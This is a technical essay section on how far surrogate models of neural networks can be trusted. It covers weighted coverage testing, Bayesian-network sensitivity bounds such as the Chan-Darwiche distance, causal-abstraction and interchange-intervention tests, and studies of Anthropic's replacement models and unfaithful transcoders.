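### Using the weights to direct testing

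The weights have a practical purpose. The coverage score of Berthier and colleagues counts every feature equally. In the 2023 paper, Alshareef and colleagues replace the equal weights with importance weights:

weighted coverage = sum over features of (weight of the feature × share of its intervals that the tests reach).

They weight the coverage of the conditional tables in the same way, and they have the test generator start with the highest-weighted feature.

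Alshareef and colleagues argue for this by pointing out that testing rarely reaches full coverage. They ran the unweighted method with 256 combinations of classifier, coverage score and settings, allowing up to 100 attempts at a new test in each run. Only two runs reached full coverage, both on CIFAR-10 with 100 starting images and features from independent component analysis. The typical run ended with coverage of about 0.87. They ask what happens if the vital part of the network lies in the missing 13%. Since a tester has to stop at some point, it makes sense to cover the most important features first.

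In one pair of runs on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the surrogate had nine features with seven intervals each, 63 in all. Without weights, the ten starting images reached 51 intervals, a coverage of 0.810. Two of the new tests each reached one more interval, which added 1/63 each time and brought the final coverage to 0.841. In the weighted run, coverage began at 0.841. The program first reached a new interval of the feature with the highest weight, 0.166, which added 0.166/7, or 0.024. Two more intervals of another feature brought coverage to about 0.896.

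Weighted coverage was also generally higher at the end of the other runs, and Alshareef and colleagues present this as an improvement. But the two scores measure different things, and the same test images can score 0.84 on one and 0.90 on the other, so a higher weighted score need not mean better tests. A fairer comparison would use an independent measure for both methods, such as the number of errors found. Alshareef describes the number of adversarial images as comparable, and in the Fashion-MNIST example the weighted run found three and the unweighted run found one.

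Weighting did not solve the original problem either. None of the weighted Fashion-MNIST runs in the thesis reached full coverage, and the best reached 0.987. The size of any gain from weighting is also uncertain. Alshareef's tables include 16 settings that use the dependence scores with independent component analysis and 100 starting images. In 13 of them, the initial coverage is the same to four decimal places with and without weights. Unequal weights should rarely produce identical scores, so the comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

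The harm that wrong weights would do depends on how the tester uses them. If the weights only decide which tests to try first, a mistake only wastes some time. Alshareef goes further and argues that high coverage of the important features gives assurance about safety even when total coverage is below 100%. If the weights are used this way, a mistake in them can make an undertested network look well tested.

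### What the authors leave open

Alshareef and colleagues are more cautious in some passages than in others. When they introduce the weights, they write only that a weight "may reflect" information the network uses at that layer. In their conclusion, they leave it to future work to determine whether the importance values can help explain a black-box model.

Their most relevant reservation concerns formal verification, which means proving that a network has some property, for example that small changes to an image never alter its label. Such proofs take a great deal of computation for large networks, and would take far less for a surrogate because it is so much smaller. But they see a potential difficulty in "whether and how" a result proved for the surrogate would transfer to the original network. They also expect that using the surrogate in a reliability assessment or a safety case would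 probably require quantifying the error, or the loss of information, that comes from replacing the network with it. Alshareef repeats both points among the open problems at the end of her thesis. The question of transfer also applies to sensitivities, since they too are results about the surrogate, and neither the papers nor the thesis quantifies the loss.

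## The view that trust needs a bound on the surrogate's error

Researchers who study Bayesian networks in their own right face the closely related problem of deciding whether a network's answers are good enough to act on when some of the numbers in its probability tables are wrong. On this view, a sensitivity is usable once the analyst can bound how far the possible errors would move the answer.

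*Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag, 2012) gives a medical example. A clinician gathers more information if the probability of pneumonia is between 0.12 and 0.64, and for one patient the model gives 0.134. One table entry, the probability that a patient with pneumonia has a raised white-cell count, is 0.7. The recommendation stays the same as long as this entry is above 0.676. If the true value could be more than 0.024 lower, the clinician shouldn't rely on the recommendation.

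Finding such limits requires knowing how a query depends on an entry. Laskey gave the slope of this dependence. In *You Only Derive Once (YODO)*, Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2022) credit Castillo and colleagues (1997) and Coupé and van der Gaag (2002) with the exact form of the whole curve. Chan and Darwiche then found limits that hold for every Bayesian network, and Renooij and van der Gaag tightened them.

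### The sensitivity function

The probability of a full combination of values is a product with one entry from each table, so an entry t appears at most once in each product. When t changes, the other entries in its row must change too, so that the row still adds up to one. The usual rule keeps their proportions by multiplying each by (1 − t)/(1 − t₀), where t₀ is the original value of t. Every product is then a constant, a constant times t, or a constant times 1 − t.

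The probability of the evidence is a sum of such products, so it is a linear function of t. So is the probability of the answer and the evidence together. Dividing the second by the first gives the sensitivity function:

query = (c₁t + c₂) / (c₃t + c₄).

On the stop-sign chain, let t be the probability of "stop" given a low B, originally 0.1, and let the query be the probability that A was high given the label "stop". Then

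P(A = high, Y = stop) = 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1t) = 0.288 + 0.04t

P(Y = stop) = 0.48 × 0.8 + 0.52t = 0.384 + 0.52t.

The ratio of the two falls from 0.75 at t = 0 to 0.67 at t = 0.1 and 0.36 at t = 1. Its slope at t = 0.1 is −0.71.

Some of these curves are much steeper. In a fire-alarm network that Chan and Darwiche use, someone has seen smoke but nobody has reported people leaving the building. If x is the network's entry for the probability of smoke when there is no fire, the probability of a fire is 0.003165/(0.9684x + 0.003165). Correcting x from 0.01 to 0.003 roughly doubles this probability, from about 0.25 to about 0.5.

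A slope can be small at an entry's current value but steep at nearby values. Suppose a cause has a prior probability of 1/101 and always produces the evidence, which otherwise appears with probability x, the entry being varied. Given the evidence, the probability of the cause is 1/(1 + 100x). At x = 0.1 the slope is −0.83, smaller in size than the usual warning level of one. But lowering x to 0.01 raises this probability from 0.09 to 0.5. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) therefore advises analysts to check how close the entry is to the point where the slope reaches one in size, which here is x = 0.09.

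### The Chan-Darwiche distance

A sensitivity function is exact, but it covers only one query and one entry. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use a single number that limits the change in every query at once. Let P and Q be two distributions over the same states, where a state is a full combination of values. For each state, divide its probability under Q by its probability under P, counting 0/0 as 1. If M is the largest of these ratios and m the smallest, the Chan-Darwiche distance is

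D(P, Q) = ln M − ln m.

The bound holds because each state's probability under Q is between m and M times its probability under P. For any event y and evidence e, Q(y, e) is a sum of state probabilities, so it is between m × P(y, e) and M × P(y, e). Likewise, Q(not y, e) is between m × P(not y, e) and M × P(not y, e). The odds of y given e are the probability of (y, e) divided by the probability of (not y, e), so moving from P to Q multiplies the odds by a factor between m/M = exp(−D) and M/m = exp(D). No query's log-odds therefore change by more than D.

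No smaller bound would hold for every query, because the odds change by a factor of exactly exp(D) when the evidence rules out all states except those with the largest and smallest ratios.

Measures that average over states don't have this property. Suppose P gives two states a probability of one in a million each, and Q raises the first to one in a thousand by lowering the probabilities of all the common states. The total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio) are both about 0.001. But if the evidence leaves only these two states, the first has a probability of 0.5 under P and 0.999 under Q. D is about 6.9, which is large enough to allow for this change.

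### One row at a time

To compute D in general, one has to compare every state. If the models differ in only one row of one table, the row is enough. Each state's probability is a product, and the change affects one factor in the states that use that row and nothing in the others. The unaffected states have a ratio of 1. Because the old and new rows both add up to one, at least one entry's ratio is 1 or more and at least one is 1 or less. The unaffected states therefore cannot set the maximum or the minimum, and D is the distance between the old row and the new one. (If the parents' combination of values has zero probability, the row has no effect at all.)

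For a variable with two values, D is simply the change in the entry's log-odds. Consider a query at 0.60, which has odds of 1.5, and two changes that each lower an entry by 0.05:

- Moving an entry from 0.95 to 0.90 changes its odds from 19 to 9, a factor of 2.11. The query's odds must end up between 0.71 and 3.17, so the query is between 0.415 and 0.760.
- Moving an entry from 0.50 to 0.45 changes its odds by a factor of 1.22. The query's odds must end up between 1.23 and 1.83, so the query is between 0.551 and 0.647.

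The same calculation works in reverse. The table shows how far an entry can fall if the analyst wants to be certain that the query moves by no more than 0.05.

| Query | Entry now at 0.50 | Entry now at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | can fall to 0.449 | can fall to 0.939 |
| 0.90 | can fall to 0.386 | can fall to 0.923 |

An analyst can apply the bound without running more queries. In the fire-alarm network, raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 produces a distribution at a distance of 0.616 from the original. Given a report of people leaving and no smoke, the probability of a fire was 0.029 before the change, so it must be between 0.016 and 0.053 afterward. The exact value is 0.021.

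If the variable has three or more values, D also depends on how the analyst adjusts the rest of the row. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*, compare several rules and prove that keeping the other entries in proportion gives the smallest distance, even when the analyst changes one entry in every row of a table. Alshareef's example row has the probabilities 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. Raising the first to 0.40 and keeping the other two in proportion gives a distance of 0.44, while splitting the remaining 0.60 equally between them gives 3.53, mostly because the second entry rises from 0.02 to 0.30.

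These one-row results also assume that each entry appears only once in a product. A hidden Markov model, the usual surrogate of a language model, uses the same tables for every token, so an entry can appear many times. Charitos and van der Gaag show that the sensitivity function for such a model is a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with the number of steps, and it may rise and fall several times. For a text of n tokens, the distance can be up to about n times the change in the entry's log-odds.

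### Extreme entries and moderate queries

The bound on log-odds also limits the slope. A small change dp in a query p changes its log-odds by dp/(p(1 − p)), and likewise for an entry x. Since the query's log-odds can't change faster than the entry's, for a binary variable

|slope| ≤ p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x)).

Chan and Darwiche first prove this inequality, then integrate it to get the bound on log-odds. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* extends it to variables with more than two values. For the fire-alarm curve at x = 0.01, the inequality limits the slope's magnitude to 18.8, and the actual magnitude is 18.6, so realistic networks can come close to the worst case.

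The limit is largest when the entry is near zero or one and the query is near one half. Chan and Darwiche construct an example in which an arbitrarily small change moves the query by 0.5. X is true with probability ε and Y with probability 1 − ε, and the evidence is that X and Y have the same value. Both true and both false are then equally likely, so the probability that Y is true is 0.5. If the probability that X is true drops from ε to zero and Y's stays at 1 − ε, both must be false, so the probability that Y is true given the evidence falls to zero.

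Surrogates of classifiers are often in this unfavourable region. Their entries are close to zero or one when one layer's features nearly determine the next layer's, and the queries that most concern a safety engineer are about images on which the classifier is close to changing its label. With an entry of 0.02, like the one in Alshareef's row, and a query of 0.5, the slope could be as large as 12.8.

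### Limits that hold for all evidence, and tighter ones

The limits described so far depend only on the current values of the entry and the query. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* shows that, on a graph of the query against the entry, these limits are two hyperbolas through the current point. One rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the other falls from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and every possible sensitivity function lies between them.

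This lets an analyst deal with many sets of observations together. Suppose a two-valued variable has a most likely value with probability 0.8, and an entry is 0.1. The most likely value can change only if its odds fall by a factor of four, so the entry can move between 0.027 and 0.308 without changing the most likely value. (The paper's text has 0.369 as the upper limit, but its formula gives 0.308.) The same range is safe for any other observations that give the most likely value a probability of at least 0.8. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) develops a similar idea for whole families of distributions. It defines a prediction's robustness as the size of perturbation at which the prediction stops being guaranteed.

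The limit is tighter when the evidence includes no descendant of the variable whose table changes, because the sensitivity function is then a straight line with a slope of at most one. This applies when an engineer observes an early feature and asks about the label, as long as the uncertain entry is in a later table. It usually doesn't apply when the engineer observes the label and asks which feature values came before it.

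For those backward queries, Renooij and van der Gaag use the probability of the evidence as a function of the entry, which is the denominator of the sensitivity function. On the chain, this is 0.384 + 0.52t. The numerator is also a straight line, and it must stay between zero and the denominator because the answer and the evidence together can't be more probable than the evidence alone. At t = 0.1, the numerator is 0.292. The steepest fall these conditions allow brings it to zero at t = 1, which gives the query a slope of −1.54 at t = 0.1. The general limit on the size of the slope is 2.46, and its true size is 0.71.

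In their example, with an entry at 0.1 and a query at 0.6, the limit falls from 2.67 to 0.95. If the function were known to be linear, the limit would be 0.67.

The general limit takes almost no computation once the analyst has the query's current value. The evidence-dependent limit needs two sweeps through the network, one inward and one outward, which give the denominators for every entry at once. The complete sensitivity functions need one more outward sweep for each query. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli obtain them by automatic differentiation, the technique programmers use to train neural networks. This took 0.055 seconds on a disaster-risk model with 21 variables and 183 entries, and they also ran it on networks with up to 100,000 entries.

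An analyst can therefore compute the exact curves for a small surrogate, and needs the general limits mainly to cover many queries or sets of observations. But the computation grows exponentially with how densely the variables are connected, which is a problem for surrogates that link every feature in one layer to every feature in the next.

### Applying the bound to a surrogate

The one-row results apply to networks with the right graph but wrong numbers, and Chan and Darwiche state this assumption about the graph when they discuss correcting a network. A surrogate's graph can also be wrong. In the invented example with features A, B₁ and B₂, every table was filled correctly, but the surrogate still gave a probability of 0.25 to a combination that never occurred.

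The distance D doesn't depend on a graph, because it compares probabilities of states. Running the original network on a stream of images produces a distribution over the same feature intervals and labels as the surrogate's, so D between the two models includes errors from both the surrogate's tables and its graph.

The following derivation does not come from the cited papers, but it needs only their bound. Suppose the original network and the surrogate are within a distance d of each other before a perturbation, and within d′ after it. For any query, let N and S be the log-odds in the original network and the surrogate before the perturbation, and N′ and S′ the log-odds after it. The difference between the two models' changes is

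(N′ − N) − (S′ − S) = (N′ − S′) − (N − S).

The first bracket on the right is at most d′ in absolute value and the second is at most d, so the two models' changes in log-odds differ by at most d + d′.

This determines the sign of an effect when the surrogate's change is larger than d + d′. In the invented figures below, d is 0.2 and d′ is 0.3 for each perturbation.

| Perturbed feature | Change in the surrogate's log-odds | Possible change in the original network |
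|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +1.0 to +2.0 |
| B | +0.8 | +0.3 to +1.3 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.9 to +0.1 |

Perturbing A or B must raise the probability in the original network too. Perturbing C might raise it or lower it.

The ranges for A and B overlap, but A still ranks above B. Both changes start from the same baseline, so any error in the baseline cancels when we subtract one from the other. The errors after the two perturbations contribute at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than the surrogate's gap of 0.7. In general, if two features move the query in the same direction and both signs are certain, the surrogate ranks them correctly when the gap is larger than the sum of their d′ values.

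If the features move the query in opposite directions and the analyst ranks them by the size of the effect, the baseline error no longer cancels. It makes one effect look too large and the other too small, so the gap must exceed 2d plus the two d′ values. If B's change had been −0.8, the gap would have needed to exceed 1.0, and the ranking of A and B would be uncertain.

This test can't be applied to Alshareef's importance weights as published, because they are shares of a total rather than changes in a query's log-odds, and she reports neither d nor d′.

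### When the distance is infinite

If one model gives zero probability to a state that the other allows, one of the ratios is zero or infinite, so D is infinite. The bound then permits any query to take any value between zero and one.

This problem is almost inevitable for surrogates with counted tables because of how they are built. They can give positive probability to combinations that the original network never produces, as in the example with B₁ and B₂, and zero probability to combinations that turn up in new images. Adding a small amount to every count removes the zeros from the surrogate, but it doesn't change which combinations the original network can produce.

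Even a finite D is hard to establish from data, because it depends on the states with the most extreme ratios, which are often the rarest. A state with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear among 60,000 images. Without further assumptions, the analyst can't tell whether the surrogate's probability for it is wrong by a factor of two or a thousand.

Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, object to the Chan-Darwiche distance partly for this reason. They argue that errors about improbable events often have little effect on a decision, and they recommend total variation distance instead. They also define the diameter of a table as the largest total variation distance between any two of its rows. Both conditional tables in the stop-sign chain have a diameter of 0.7, so a change in the probabilities of A shrinks to at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49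 of its size by the time it reaches the label. On this chain, it shrinks to exactly 0.49.

Total variation distance is always finite, and it bounds the error of any query without evidence. For a query with evidence, the bound is the distance divided by the probability of the evidence. If the distance is 0.01, the error is at most 0.02 when the evidence occurs on half of the images. When the evidence occurs on 1% of them, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee because no error can be larger. Total variation is therefore a reasonable choice for questions about typical images. The dependence of D on small probabilities is harder to dismiss as a defect when a safety engineer asks about rare images.

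An analyst who cares about only a few queries can avoid the problem. The derivation of d + d′ also holds if d and d′ are limits on the error in one query's log-odds rather than distances between whole distributions. These limits are easy to estimate when the evidence is common. If 10,000 test images have a high A and the original network labels 73% of them "stop", the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.02. The guarantee covers only that query and is subject to the usual statistical uncertainty.

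### Why closeness before the perturbation is not enough

The analyst doesn't need d′ for a change of evidence. Replacing the observation A = high with A = low changes neither distribution, so D limits the error of both answers. The two models' changes in log-odds therefore differ by at most 2d.

A small d gives no protection under an intervention, because an intervention replaces the distributions themselves. Suppose that the surrogate has an arrow from B to the label and matches the original network's probabilities for B and the label exactly, so d is zero and no comparison of the models' unperturbed outputs could distinguish them. In the original network, B doesn't affect the label, and the two are correlated only because an activation that the analyst didn't extract influences both. If an engineer forces B to be high, the probability of "stop" in the surrogate rises from 0.436 to 0.8,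 an increase of 1.64 in log-odds. In the original network it stays at 0.436, so the two models are then at least 1.64 apart.

The analyst therefore needs evidence about d′, and the direct way to get it is to perturb the original network. But this shows how the original network responds, so the surrogate is unnecessary for that perturbation. The surrogate saves work only if a bound on d′ obtained from some perturbations also holds for untried ones.

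## The view that both models must be perturbed in the same way

Under the definition used by researchers on causal abstraction, a simplified model is good only if interventions on it and on the original network have matching effects.

### Two routes to the same summary

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) explains the condition with a climate example. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points in the equatorial Pacific, and the winds affect the temperatures. The simple model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable. A function τ maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the simple model.

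Suppose a scientist wants to know what a change in the winds would do to the temperature pattern. She can make the change in the detailed model, compute the new temperatures and summarise them with τ. Or she can summarise the change first, make it in the simple model and read off the temperature pattern. The simple model is an exact abstraction if both routes lead to the same result for every allowed intervention and all external conditions:

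τ(detailed model after the intervention) = simple model after the summarised intervention.

For probabilistic models, such as Bayesian networks, the two routes must lead to the same probability distribution. Making no change can count as an intervention, so ordinary prediction is one case of the condition.

The word "allowed" is needed because many detailed interventions have no simple counterpart. Changing the wind at one location doesn't determine the overall wind pattern. Similarly, setting one neuron of an image classifier to a value doesn't usually determine which interval a hidden feature falls in, because the feature is a weighted sum of many neurons.

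Beckers and colleagues expect most scientific models to meet the condition only approximately. They call a simple model an approximate abstraction with error α if the two routes never differ by more than α, using whatever measure of difference the user chooses. For probabilistic models, they average the difference over the external conditions for each intervention, then take the largest average. Averaging can give a much smaller error than taking the maximum. If the two routes give different labels on 5% of images under an intervention, and each mismatch counts as 1, the maximum difference is 1 and the average is 0.05.

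A simple intervention can also correspond to many detailed ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of someone who sets a room to 70°F and doesn't mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest. They therefore let the user weight the detailed interventions by how likely each one is. "Set feature A to high" is just as ambiguous, because "high" covers a range of values and each value is compatible with many patterns of activation.

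### Swapping values between two inputs

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) extend this theory and use it as a foundation for interpreting neural networks. The usual test is an interchange intervention, which takes a value from the network's run on one input (the source) and inserts it into the run on another (the base).

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it first computes the subtotal S of the first two. With the base input (1, 2, 3), the subtotal is 3 and the output is 6. With the source input (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9. Replacing the base subtotal with the source subtotal should give 9 + 3 = 12. To test this, the researcher runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. This pair of inputs passes the test if the output is 12, but if it is still 6, those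 activations don't play the role of S.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base and source pairs on which the two models' outputs agree after the swap. A quantity such as S may be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore rotates the activation space, so that the researcher can swap a coordinate along any direction instead of a whole neuron.

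This score can be low even when every ordinary output is right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four possible inputs but has an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. The simple model has two intermediate variables and the four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 32 possible swaps. Six of these fail. A training step on swapped values then raised the accuracy to 100% without changing the network's behaviour on the four inputs.

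### A perfect fit with the wrong effect

The following counterexample, which is not from the cited papers, shows that a surrogate can fail the test badly even when its probabilities are exactly right.

An early layer of a network contains two quantities, A and C, each either +1 or −1. C is +1 on half of the images, like a fair coin, and A equals C on 90% of images whichever value C has. The next layer computes B = C and makes no use of A. The analyst extracts A and B but not C, and draws an arrow from A to B. Counting images fills the tables as follows:

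| Event | Parent's value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A = +1 | no parent | 0.5 |
| B = +1 | A = +1 | 0.9 |
| B = +1 | A = −1 | 0.1 |

These tables reproduce the joint distribution of A and B exactly. For instance, A and B are both +1 on 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of images, in the surrogate and in the network. Every query about A and B therefore has the right answer, and more images would not change the tables.

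Now the analyst sets A. In the surrogate, B is +1 with probability 0.9 when A is set to +1 and 0.1 when A is set to −1, so the intervention has an effect of 0.8. In the neural network, B still equals C, so this probability is 0.5 either way and the effect is zero. The Chan-Darwiche distance between the two models is zero before the intervention and ln 9, or about 2.2, after it.

An interchange intervention reveals the error. If we copy A = +1 from a source image into a base image where A and C are both −1, B should be +1 nine times out of ten according to the surrogate's table, but the network always gives B = −1.

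Extracting C as well would repair the surrogate. B's table would then have a row for each combination of A and C, and the rows would show that B follows C whatever the value of A. But the data on A and B contain no sign that C is missing.

### A matched test for a Bayesian-network surrogate

The same idea leads to a practical test for surrogates whose hidden features are principal components. The test measures sensitivity agreement, or how similarly the two models' outputs change under the same perturbation.

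1. Choose a feature, a target interval and a sample of images. Record the original network's probability of "stop" for each image.
2. For each image, draw a target value from the values that training images have in that interval. If the feature's current value is v, the target is v′ and the feature's direction is a vector w of length one, add (v′ − v)w to the layer's neuron values. The layer's other features stay the same because their directions are at right angles to w.
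3. Apply the activation function, run the remaining layers and record the new probability of "stop".
4. In the surrogate, set the feature to the same interval. Keep the other features of that layer and of earlier layers at the image's own intervals, let later features respond, and compute the change in the same probability.
5. Average the changes over the images and compare the two models.

The surrogate's label table has to count the labels the network predicts. Alshareef's table counts true labels, so part of any disagreement between the surrogate and the network would come from the network's mistakes.

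The comparison has three parts, which can come out differently. In these invented results, the engineer has moved four features in turn.

| Feature | Change in P(stop), surrogate | Change in P(stop), original network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| 2 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| 4 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The effects have the same sign in both models for features 1 to 3 but not for feature 4. The order of the features by size of effect is also the same in both models, but the surrogate's effects are more than twice as large as the network's. An engineer could use this surrogate to decide which feature to test first, but not to estimate how often a shift in feature 1 would change the label.

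The engineer can test missing arrows too. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes doing this for forecasting models by changing one variable while holding the rest of the input fixed. If the explanation has no arrow from that variable to another, the forecast for the other should not change. In a layered surrogate with no arrow from feature A to the label, the engineer would change A while holding the extracted features of later layers at their original values. If the label still changes, A affects it through activations that the surrogate leaves out.

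Some researchers rebuild a layer's activations from the extracted features instead of adding a vector to the activations. This introduces an error because the features don't capture everything. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses a baseline run that rebuilds the activations but edits no feature. It measures the effect of an edit as the difference from this baseline, so the rebuilding error doesn't count as part of the effect.

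### Anthropic's replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind on language models at the AI company Anthropic. The surrogate is a replacement model, which keeps some parts of the original network and replaces others with more readable components. It has no probability tables, but researchers use it, like a Bayesian network, to find out which features influence an output.

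A language model's layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. It has millions of features, but only around a hundred are active on a typical token. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the original MLP outputs, with a penalty for using many features.

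The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. With it, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.

A replacement model that errs on half of the prompts is too inaccurate to explain the original, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They freeze the attention patterns at their original values and add the remaining errors back as constants. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Similarly, adding a constant to a curve can make it meet another curve at a point without giving it the same slope there.

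To check the slopes, the researchers perturbed the original model. In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, was asked to add 36 and 59. In the replacement model, one path computed the last digit and others estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for the final digit 6, the original model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit but kept its estimate of the tens. When they reversed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

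*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why such a check provides some evidence even though the features come from the substitute. A substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers swapped a "Texas" feature for a "California" one, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

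Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more systematically on 20 prompts, removing every feature in turn and recording how much later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influences in the replacement model was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. This is good evidence about rank but none about sign, because both quantities were absolute values.

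In a separate experiment, they applied the same perturbation to both models and compared the resulting changes in activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of 37 degrees) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, the error would be 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the replacement model's change had the best possible length. So one layer after the perturbation, most of the error comes from the direction of the change and little from its size.

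Further on, the errors compound. The direction gradually worsens, and the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The larger transcoders reproduced the original's outputs more often but showed signs of slightly worse agreement under perturbation, so how well a transcoder matched the outputs was a poor guide to how good its sensitivities were.

The successful case studies are weaker evidence than they seem. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost certain to appear, so only the knock-on effects provide a test. The researchers usually perturbed groups of features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well past zero to change the output. They describe this validation as "very coarse" and would like to predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other. A safety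 engineer who asks how an early feature affects a label is asking about an effect across many layers, where the measured agreement was worst.

### How a replacement can get the effects wrong

Later work has identified reasons for the disagreement. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. When one data point, with its first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that activated on this point and produced its whole output by itself. A penalty on active features is smaller when one feature is active than when three are.

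The transcoder's output at that point is about right, but its sensitivities are wrong. In the original, the first output depends only on the first input, but the transcoder's feature responds to all three inputs together, so changing the second input also changes the first output. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two models' Jacobians, the tables of how much each output changes per unit change in each input. This removed the memorised feature, although some others remained slightly distorted. He presents the results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where some of the original's small sensitivities may be side effects of packing many features into few neurons.

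*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) describes a different error, in which the replacement skips a step. According to a write-up on the forum LessWrong, the researchers set a small network's weights by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network's first layer works out the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network perfectly on all 16 inputs, but it computed the answer directly from the inputs, with no active features in the second layer.

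Cutting the link between the network's two layers makes the answer fail, but an analyst who read this replacement would conclude that the intermediate results don't affect the answer. The researchers attribute the problem to the training penalty, which increases less when an existing feature contributes to later layers than when a new one activates. They also found signs of the problem in real language models. In GPT-2, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders that write to only one layer had no such imbalance. This evidence is indirect because the true steps in GPT-2 are unknown.

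Single-layer transcoders also have problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 of them and found that some features closely copy individual neurons of the original. These features accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. The remaining features matched the original's local sensitivities much less well and varied more between training runs, even though many of them represented recognisable concepts.

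Researchers do not always test for this. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model chose the same next token as a small language model 98.7% of the time, and concludes that a poor replacement can't explain why one kind of circuit was missing. Causal abstraction does not support that conclusion, because the XOR transcoder matched the original's output on every input and still lacked one of the original's steps.

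### Alignments that pass too easily

Critics of causal abstraction object that a model can pass the test without describing the network. To compare the two, the researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the simple model's variables, and a sufficiently flexible map can produce a match on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any map is allowed, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm. The test is therefore informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks store information.

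Most researchers assume that features are directions in activation space, and so they consider only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists find arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others find them too restrictive. It also notes that small networks can represent sequences in a clearly non-linear way.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps are not safe either. Its example adds one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A researcher then picks the direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

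If "the man" is the base and "the woman" is the source, the two inputs differ along the chosen direction only because of the useless neuron. But copying the source's value along that direction also moves the base towards "plural" by half the gap in the neuron's value. If the gap is large enough, the verb changes to "are". By the standard of the test, the verb now depends on gender, which it never does in normal use. The researchers found such features, which they call parasite features, in real language models, for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching behaviour under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

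This objection is weaker against a surrogate built from principal components. The maps in these experiments come from a search for directions that pass the test, whereas principal component analysis fixes the directions before anyone intervenes. Still, the same mixture can arise by accident. Suppose that in the example with A, B and C, one neuron holds A and another holds C. Because the two are strongly correlated, the first principal component is the diagonal between them, (A + C)/√2. Moving an image from one end of this feature to the other changes both A and C, so B changes as the surrogate predicts. The surrogate is right about the feature's effect, but anyone who labels the feature "A" because it tracks A closely will be wrong about what the network uses.

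An intervention can also reproduce a published effect without confirming its explanation. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports an attempt to replicate, on openly available models, Anthropic's finding that a language model plans words of a poem in advance. The intervention produced a response curve of the same shape, but no probe found the planned-word features that the original study described.

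### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Perturbing a network may put it in a state that no input produces, and its response in that state may be unrelated to how it handles real images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common interventions often move activations away from their natural distribution. The paper distinguishes harmless shifts, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that are normally dormant. A training method that keeps the altered activations closer to natural ones makes pernicious shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

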